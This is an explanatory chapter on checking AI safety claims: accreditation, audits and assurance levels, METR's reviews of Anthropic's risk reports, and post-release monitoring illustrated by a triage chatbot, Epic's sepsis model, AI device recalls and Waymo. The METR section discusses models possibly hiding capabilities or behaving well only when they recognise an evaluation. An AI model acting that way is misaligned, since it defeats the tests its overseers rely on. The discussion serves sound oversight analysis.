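Anyone can open a testing laboratory or sell certificates, and the usual check on such businesses is accreditation. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or DAkkS in Germany, examines whether a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial enough for particular kinds of work. Three international standards matter most for AI.

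| Standard | Who gets accredited | What the accreditation body examines | What a buyer of the invented chatbot could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Staff, methods, equipment and handling of uncertainty | How many urgent calls release 3.2 missed in a described test |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Impartiality, competence and the way the certifier reaches decisions | Whether release 3.2 meets the requirements of a named scheme |
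| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Auditors' knowledge of AI and the time they spend on an audit | Whether the provider organises its AI work as ISO/IEC 42001 requires |

Accreditation covers only the activities on a published list, called the scope. A laboratory accredited only to measure radio interference is not accredited to count the heart attacks an AI system misses, but its website may show the same accreditation logo as a laboratory that is. Buyers should look up the scope, which takes a few minutes.

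ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory that declares a pass or a fail to document how it took uncertainty into account, a rule that also suits mitigation claims. Suppose a laboratory passed the hypothetical chatbot because it missed 6 of 400 urgent calls, or 1.5%, which is below the 2% threshold. The laboratory would at least have to disclose that it had ignored the uncertainty range around the 1.5%.

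Under ISO/IEC 17065, the people who evaluate a product can't also decide whether to certify it, and the certifier can't have advised on its design. These rules make the decision more impartial, but they don't make the requirements stricter. A certifier could correctly confirm that a provider had met a lenient limit that the provider chose itself.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that a risk fell

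A supplier that has no test of its product may offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead. Before issuing one, an auditor checks that the company has an AI policy, has assigned responsibility for it, assesses and treats risks by a defined method, audits itself, and has managers review the results. The auditor reads samples of the records to see whether staff follow the procedures.

Suppose the invented provider sets its limit at 8% because it expects to miss 7% of urgent callers. It can follow every procedure and deserve its certificate. If it later improves the warning rule so that it misses only 1%, the certificate stays the same, so the certificate cannot be evidence that the risk fell.

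Management system certificates usually run for three years, with a shorter visit each year, and the provider may replace its language model several times in that period. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so the invented provider could include its development office and leave out the subcontractor that routes calls to nurses.

Kim and colleagues describe two strands of auditing research that rarely overlap. "Process audits" examine governance and quality management, while "technology-oriented audits" examine what a system can do. Their own method combines the two. They assume that good design and governance lead to better behaviour, but they do not try to establish that causal link. The assumption is plausible, since a company that keeps a register of its tests is more likely to notice a bad one. Comparing the products of certified and uncertified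 companies would not establish the link, because careful companies may be more likely to seek certificates.

### What access lets a checker find

An outsider who has only the invented clinic's phone number can place calls and count misses. She can't tell whether the warning rule or the language model sent a caller to the nurse, so she can't check that the rule caused the improvement. She needs a test copy of the system on which she can switch the rule off to check that. She also needs the dated versions of the phrase list to find out whether a developer copied phrases from the test calls, and recordings to check the nurses' labels.

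An auditor does not need to check every call. Suppose the provider reports 9 misses in 972 urgent calls but has wrongly recorded another 15 as correct, so the true count is 24 and the claim is unresolved. If the auditor draws calls at random from the 963 recorded as correct, the chance of including at least one of the 15 is about 38% with 30 calls, 81% with 100 and 97% with 200. At five minutes a call, a nurse could check 200 in about 17 hours. Finding one wrong label doesn't prove dishonesty, but it is a reason to draw more calls. The auditor has to choose the calls, because a provider that chooses them can leave out the 15.

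A disclosure by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows that outside testing can miss gaps in a company's safeguards. Anthropic runs classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and first released models with this protection in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. A red team testing the public product would probably have found the filters working and had no reason to suspect the gap. Outsiders could learn of it only through access to Anthropic's internal configuration or from the company itself, which disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report.

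### Four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. They count a system as "frontier" if it is general-purpose and no more than a year behind the best.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What auditors can assess | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | A baseline for frontier AI generally |
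| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in its systems | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still fewer assumptions on trust | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Research and early pilots, since it is not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect a company that sets out to mislead | Whether significant deception has taken place | Research first, with pilots after those for AAL-3 |

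The levels rate the audit, not the company's safety. An AAL-2 audit could conclude that a developer's safeguards are poor, so a company that advertises "AAL-2" without the findings tells its customers very little about its safety.

At AAL-1, auditors who rely on what the company gives them can find errors in the evidence for a mitigation claim, but they may not learn about a failed test that the company left out. In the invented clinic, an AAL-1 auditor could recount the misses in the 972-call test. An auditor with access closer to AAL-2 could search the provider's systems for other tests and ask engineers privately how many were run.

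Brundage and colleagues base confidence in an audit on whether its findings are still current, as well as on how deep it went. AI systems change so often that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to treat it as expired once those assumptions no longer hold. Periodic deep reviews would cover matters that change slowly, such as governance, and automated monitoring would cover settings that can change overnight. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. In the invented chatbot example, a change to the phrase list would make the finding about the 2% claim expire until somebody repeated the replay.

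### Accepting a conclusion while doubting the evidence

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In one review, it agreed with the company's conclusion but not with its reasons. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings as low. It had rated that risk as very low in February.

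Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, and that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all of its behaviour and is unknown to Anthropic. Another claim is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or more limited misalignment. A model can be low-risk because it cannot do much damage, because it has no tendency to try, or because something would stop it. Evidence for any one of these would support a low rating.

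METR's best guess, given in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

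A reviewer of the invented chatbot could agree that it is unlikely to cause a death this month, because it answers only ten calls a day, and still think the evidence for the warning rule is poor. Her agreement depends on the number of calls, so it would no longer apply once the clinic opened the line to the whole city. Likewise, METR's agreement is not evidence that Anthropic's safeguards work. That agreement also may not last, because METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

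Anthropic's argument about unknown, pervasive misalignment illustrates part of the difficulty. It draws on four sources: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic judges that each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining them this way is sound if the four could go wrong only for separate reasons. But if models behave well whenever they recognise an evaluation, at least the experience with earlier models and the alignment tests could mislead together. Anthropic lists models' awareness of being evaluated among the limitations of its assessment.

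### What the withheld material changed

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. The internal version included examples that the public one left out, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Something similar happened with another part of the August report, on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic told the public that the work had become significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated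 that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the company was to a figure that mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

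In both cases, the evidence was less favourable once the withheld material was included. Two examples from one company don't establish a pattern, but they are a good reason to ask a reviewer whether the private evidence was better or worse than the public.

A reviewer with more access may be able to show readers less of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. In response, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where the conclusion depends on trust, but they still cannot re-analyse the result.

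A reviewer's right to publish matters as much as its access to the evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR reports that its conclusions did not change before publication. But the power to veto still weakens a whole series of reviews, because readers can't know whether the company blocked others.

METR had taken on that review before Anthropic announced different terms on 15 October 2026, five days before the review appeared, so the reviewers did not have the access that the new terms give. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the internal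 tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic gives up its veto but can still require redactions in narrow categories that it defines in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For its November assessment, which had begun in August, METR reports broader terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. It is too early to judge how the narrower terms work in practice.

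A review can also improve the evidence. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a February report by Anthropic. In the original, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The updated version took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make, and an appendix listed the differences between the two versions. If the invented provider corrects its file after an auditor's criticism, readers should likewise be able to see both the criticism and the correction.

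### Objections to outside audits

An outside check can be expensive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held around fifteen interviews. That is more than 27 weeks of one person's work, mostly on a single question. A frontier developer can easily afford this, but the invented provider probably can't. Brundage and colleagues would match the depth of an audit to its purpose and automate procedures where possible. A small provider may do better to pay a nurse to spend 17 hours on randomly drawn calls, because her work bears directly on the 2% claim.

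**Confidentiality.** One objection to letting auditors in is that details of a safeguard can help attackers, and training methods are valuable to competitors. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. A developer could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on its premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This answers the objection but does much less for the public, because people outside still have to decide whether to believe the auditor, as METR's redacted evidence shows.

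An auditor of a frontier developer needs to understand AI evaluation, security and corporate governance, and few organisations cover all three. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia, subcontracting and a tiered accreditation programme. They also want the supply of auditors to grow rapidly without a loss of quality. This is difficult because strict accreditation keeps out incompetent firms but also slows the entry of good ones. Until there are more qualified auditors, people who are still learning the job will probably carry out some of the audits.

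An auditor who depends on fees from the company it audits has a reason not to lose that client. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial relationships, that contracts be standardised so companies can't shop for a lenient firm, and that people wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. METR avoided the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment from Anthropic for the eleven-week assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

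Evaluators can depend on AI companies for more than money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) firmly concludes that METR is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

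The essay appeared a month before Anthropic published its new terms, which answer part of the essay's criticism by ending the veto. The essay's point about revocation still stands. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors inside large banks, but a bank can't end its inspectors' access. Revocable access doesn't make METR's findings wrong, and METR's criticism of the August report is some evidence that it will publish unwelcome findings. Still, an evaluator whose access the company cannot end deserves more weight.

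Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. Companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about this risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and nobody has settled methods for measuring it. The objection is strong for that risk but much weaker for a triage chatbot, where an auditor can count urgent callers. It also suggests that any provider would do well to write a falsifiable claim first and then pay someone to check it.

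### Trials of assurance on working systems

Most proposals for auditing AI have little evidence behind them, but Kim and colleagues tested theirs in two early trials on systems in actual use. Their method consists of a document setting out who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for each group involved, a table for scoring the system against good practice, and a template for the final report. They applied it to a tool that tags business documents in a large private company and to one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experienced practitioners.

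The method worked in both organisations and revealed problems specific to each system. Kim and colleagues also learned that assessors need room to adapt the procedure and that the timing of an assessment matters. The evidence is encouraging but thin, because the people who designed the method also applied it and did not compare it with a simpler review. Kim and colleagues call for large, long-running studies to establish its practical value.

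Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot was broader. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's media and technology authority, started it in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The organisers thought that too much testing focused on the safety of underlying models and too little on the reliability of whole applications. An application can fail at more points than a model alone, because it connects the model to an organisation's data and existing systems. The tolerable error also depends on the use, and is lower in a clinic than in customer service.

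Human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB). So even if the invented clinic hires a testing firm that can run 972 calls overnight, its nurses still have to decide which of those calls were urgent.

The pilot also contributed to a voluntary starter kit for testing applications. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks the kit covered at that stage: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. A triage provider could test for all four and still miss its main risk, because a chatbot that tells a woman with "indigestion" to wait may not have invented facts, said anything offensive or leaked data. The pilot's successor, which OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes as ongoing, has connected deployers with testers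 since July 2025. It aims, among other things, to inform new testing standards, so a supplier shouldn't present participation as certification.

### Audit duties that now have dates

Some of the largest developers will soon have to hire outside checkers, however well developed the methods are by then. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six of them agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

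The pledge commits companies to an outside audit but doesn't specify what auditors must test. It sets no error rate, number of cases or level of access. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor could satisfy such standards by confirming that a control exists and has an owner, without measuring whether it reduces harm. Because the pledge is voluntary, a company that appoints a friendly auditor and gives it little access may lose credibility but would not be breaking the law.

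Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits start in 2028. The duty falls on the developer as an organisation, so an audit may not test any particular safeguard. Buyers should check whether the auditor looked only at whether the company followed its own safety procedures or also at whether those procedures worked. Because some companies release several models a year, an annual report may also describe a model that customers no longer use.

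Neither duty would apply to the invented provider, because it is not a frontier developer, but both might apply to the company that supplies its language model. An audit of that company would not cover the warning rule, the phrase list or the queue for the nurses. If the clinic wants an outsider to check the 2% claim, its contract has to require the check and give the auditor the right to choose the calls, see earlier failed tests and publish the result.

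## Comparing the claim with outcomes after release

An auditor who recounts the misses in the invented chatbot's test learns how it handled 972 recorded calls. The clinic cares about future callers, and the claim that the chatbot tells at most 2% of urgent adult callers to wait is a prediction about them. Post-market monitoring can show whether the prediction came true if the monitoring measures the same thing as the test.

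### Setting up the comparison

The outcome must have the same definition after release as it had in the test. In the test, a call counted as urgent if either of two nurses thought so, and "keep an eye on it" counted as advice to wait. After release, counting complaints is much easier than applying these definitions. A clinic that received three complaints about 1,000 urgent calls might report a failure rate of 0.3%, but that figure mainly measures how often people complain. If the clinic has to switch to an easier measure, it should first apply both measures to the same few hundred calls to learn how far they differ.

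The clinic has to count exposures, which here are urgent calls, as well as misses. It takes about 20,000 calls a year, of which about 1,000 are urgent. If its nurses review 1,000 random calls, they will find about 50 urgent ones, with about one miss if the true miss rate is 2% and two if it is 4%. A single clinic can't tell those rates apart, so the provider has to pool its customers' calls. Reviewing 5,000 random calls a quarter would yield about 250 urgent ones and take around 417 hours, most of one nurse's working time.

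The provider needs a comparison group to check that the warning rule lowers the rate, though not to check the 2% limit. Clinics that don't have the rule yet can serve as that group. Once every clinic has the rule, the provider can replay a sample of each month's calls with it switched off.

The provider never hears about some failures. A caller whom the chatbot wrongly reassures may recover at home, go to hospital without mentioning the call, or die, and none of these produces a complaint. The clinic can phone back some of the callers it told to wait and, where the law allows, match its call list against emergency admissions. Comparing the results also gives an estimate of how many missed cases neither method found. Suppose admissions reveal 12 missed cases and call-backs reveal 10, with 6 on both lists. The call-backs found half of the 12 cases in the admissions records. If they also found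 half of all missed cases, the total is 20, which is 4 more than the 16 on the two lists combined.

That estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a caller's chance of being on the other. People too ill to answer the phone are likely to be in hospital, which would make 20 too high. People who avoid doctors and ignore unknown numbers would be missing from both lists, which would make the estimate too low.

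Finally, the provider should decide before release which results will trigger a new test and what happens if nobody completes it, so that a manager can't explain away one bad quarter after another. With 250 urgent calls a quarter, a system at the 2% limit has ten or more misses in about 3% of quarters, and a system at 4% does in about 54%. A trigger at ten misses a quarter would therefore catch the worse system within a year about 96% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in roughly one year in eight for a system at the limit. If nobody completes the new test, the plan could require, for example, that the chatbot stop answering alone after 30 days.

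### When the callers change and the system does not

Suppose the invented system misses 1% of typical urgent callers and 5% of urgent callers with limited English. In the test, 80% of urgent calls came from typical callers. After release, a district with many recent immigrants starts using the line, and the two groups become equal in size.

| | True miss rate | Share of urgent calls in the test | Share in live use |
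|---|---|---|---|
| Typical callers | 1% | 80% | 50% |
| Callers with limited English | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **1.8%** | **3.0%** |

The overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8% in the test and 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3.0% in live use. The live rate exceeds the 2% limit, although the system has not changed and neither group gets worse advice than before. For every 1,000 urgent calls, 30 callers receive dangerous advice instead of the 18 expected from the test.

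The provider could have predicted this. The overall rate reaches 2% when callers with limited English make up 25% of urgent calls, so that share is a natural trigger, and the clinic can track it without waiting for anyone to be harmed. With a separate 2% limit for each group, the provider would have found the problem even earlier, because the system exceeds that limit for callers with limited English from the start.

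The same arithmetic helps to separate causes. If the live miss rate were 3.5% with the two groups equal in size, the change in callers would explain the rise from 1.8% to 3.0%, and the remaining half a percentage point would need another explanation. However, the calculation depends on the group rates, which a test may estimate imprecisely. A test with 972 urgent calls would include about 194 from callers with limited English, and ten misses among them would be compatible with a true rate from about 2.5% to 9%.

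### Other reasons for a gap

A live result can also differ from the test for reasons unrelated to the mix of callers. Each reason needs its own trigger, as in these examples from the invented clinic.

| Cause | What could happen | Trigger for a new test |
|---|---|---|
| A new version | The supplier replaces the language model overnight | Any change to the model, prompts, phrase list or call routing |
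| A safeguard switched off or ignored | The rule fires, but nurses leave the transferred calls waiting | The rule is off for an hour, or the typical wait for a nurse passes two minutes |
| Different user behaviour | Callers learn to say "chest pain" to reach a person, and nurses stop trusting the rule | The share of calls on which the rule fires changes by a third |
| A different outcome measure | The clinic starts counting emergencies that a hospital confirmed, not those its nurses identified | Any change of definition, scorer or data source |

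Rerunning the original test on the live system can quickly narrow these down. If the system again misses about 9 of the 972 calls, it probably hasn't changed, and the provider should look at the callers, the nurses or the measurement. User behaviour is the hardest to anticipate in a laboratory, as Bean and colleagues found when participants left out symptoms that the models needed.

### Epic's sepsis model

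The best-known gap between a developer's figure and results in hospitals exists partly because the two used different outcome measures. It involves a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, and the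 AUC was 0.63.

Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the outside researchers used a clinical definition. One of the researchers said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but that billing codes alone are imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The two figures could both be correct, but the lower one is more relevant to a hospital that wants its doctors to recognise sick patients, because it is based on the clinical definition.

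Later work supports the lower figure as an average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies covering 922,754 cases and finds 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that individual results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Because results varied this much, a hospital could not have relied on Epic's result or another hospital's.

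In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

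Much of the burden on staff remained. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. Catching that share of cases required a threshold score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more patients with sepsis than it expected.

The detection rate also depends on which cases are counted. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who already had sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. A threshold that detects 60% of the remaining cases therefore detects only about 42% of all cases.

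A system in use can also influence the outcome that evaluators use to judge it. The study defined suspected infection partly by doctors' orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct even if the patient was not infected. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests the effect was small, but anyone monitoring a safeguard should check for a similar effect.

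There is good evidence that the new version predicts well, but the study was not designed to test whether fewer patients died. Monitoring also achieves little if no one has to act on the results. As of August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the original version, four years after outsiders had measured its weakness.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

The sepsis studies followed one product. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern across 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. They matched the devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024 and read the FDA's summaries to see whether each manufacturer had reported any clinical validation. Most such devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which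 is for products that resemble an existing one and does not require prospective testing on people.

Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950 devices, some of them several times, for 182 recall events in all. Faulty diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of them. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The early recalls are consistent with users finding faults that a test before release should have caught.

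Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% range 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of manufacturer, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. For example, if manufacturers recalled 3% of devices with reported validation, that ratio would mean they recalled about 8% of those without it.

This association has several possible explanations. Validation may catch faults before release, or careful companies may both validate more and build better products. Some manufacturers may also have done studies that the FDA's summaries leave out. Sales may matter too, because a fault is more likely to be found in a device used in a thousand hospitals than in one used in ten. The analysis did not adjust for units sold. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but 99% of the recalled units. Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest that investor pressure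 to launch quickly may contribute, but larger sales could explain at least some of this pattern.

Other work has similar findings. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* identifies missing information on clinical studies as one of the factors most strongly linked to recalls. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* counts 43 recalled devices among 903 and finds reported clinical studies for only 13 of the 43. That last figure means little unless we know how many of the other 860 devices had such studies.

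Recalls are also an incomplete measure of failure. A manufacturer that monitors its product closely will find more to recall, and one that quietly corrects a fault in a routine update may not appear in the database. The absence of a recall therefore gives a buyer only weak evidence that a device works.

### Waymo's crash record and the choice of human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes a much more detailed comparison. By its own analysis, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 183 crashes instead of the roughly 1,024 expected at the human rate. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent, with about 3 instead of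 the expected 58.

Waymo did the analysis itself, but outsiders can redo the calculation because Waymo publishes the mileage, identifies each crash by its number in a federal database, and uses methods that have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The figure for human drivers most needs checking because it depends on several choices.

Waymo has to report even minor contact, whereas human drivers often don't call the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate, assuming that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be smaller, but still about 74%.

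The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo argues that including them shows how its cars change the existing level of safety, which is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to admit the cars. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a comparison with sober taxi drivers, but Waymo knows of no public data for this. If taxi drivers crashed half as often as the average driver, Waymo's reduction relative to them would be about 64%. They would have to crash less than a fifth as often as the average driver to match Waymo.

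Waymo weights the injury rate for human drivers towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its own injury rate is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 65% lower in Los Angeles, mostly because the human rates differ. Across cities, Waymo's rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates tend to be higher late at night.

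The human rate covers surface streets but not freeways. A reader should check whether Waymo's 271 million miles also exclude freeways. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile, so including them would make Waymo look better against human drivers than it should. Either way, the 82% figure doesn't compare Waymo with people driving on freeways.

Waymo's advantage on city streets is large and holds under each of these checks. Waymo says the comparison is not meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough. For that, it relies on a safety case that it prepares before release.

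### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

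Waymo had already tried to stop its cars from driving into construction zones and closed lanes. In April, six cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo restricted freeway driving, issued a recall and updated the software on every driverless car by 29 June. A robotaxi recall can be just a software update.

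*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. It filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, and the only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways. A second recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), this recall followed a collision at an intersection, and Waymo completed the update for it on 6 November.

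The 82% reduction and the hazard can both be real because a rare situation barely changes an average over hundreds of millions of miles. If each of the 13 cars in the April and May incidents had been in a crash that injured somebody, in or near a place where people were working, Waymo's total would have risen from about 183 injury crashes to about 196, and its reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

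Another reason to judge the hazard separately is that the cars share software, so they can misread the same cones in the same way. Seven cars made the mistake on one day in May, and three did on one day in November. When a human driver misjudges a closure, the next driver may well get it right. A fleet's failures can cluster, which makes a bad day much worse than the average rate implies.

The DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving because incidents recurred after earlier corrections. The restriction was reasonable given that recurrence, and because it left the well-supported benefit on city streets in place. A defender of Waymo could fairly object that human drivers also enter work zones, and that passengers who lose their freeway ride may travel with a more dangerous driver. Nobody can settle that objection without knowing how often human drivers enter closed lanes, but the DMV's decision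 did not depend on that rate.

The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. For lane closures, the evidence should be measured by how many closures a car meets rather than how many miles it drives. Cars would have to handle about 3,000 independent closures without a mistake to show that they enter at most one closed lane in 1,000, according to the arithmetic that Kalra and Paddock applied to deaths. Waymo can collect some of these encounters safely because it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

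### A fix is also a mitigation claim

Waymo's problem with school buses shows why a repair needs its own follow-up. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what others would do. The software in some cars then calculated that they were blocking the bus.

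Waymo fairly quickly detected a fault that had appeared with a new version. Its monitoring identified the first known case on 22 September, although the police had issued no citation for it. By 17 November Waymo had tested a fix and installed it on all affected cars.

The correction may not have been enough. School buses in Austin carry cameras, which gave the city's school district evidence independent of Waymo. Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 illegal passes by January and that the passes continued after the December recall. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete.

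*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. Both statements can be true if the later violations ended in early spring. But citations are a weaker measure than camera footage, because someone must notice the violation and the police must act. A count of citations would have missed the first known case. The number of stopped buses that the cars met before and after the update would settle the matter better than either side's count.

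When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it knew of one serious incident. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week, so NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened without being reported. A clinic that hears of one missed heart attack after 20,000 calls should draw the same conclusion and search its records for others.

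### Legal duties to monitor and report

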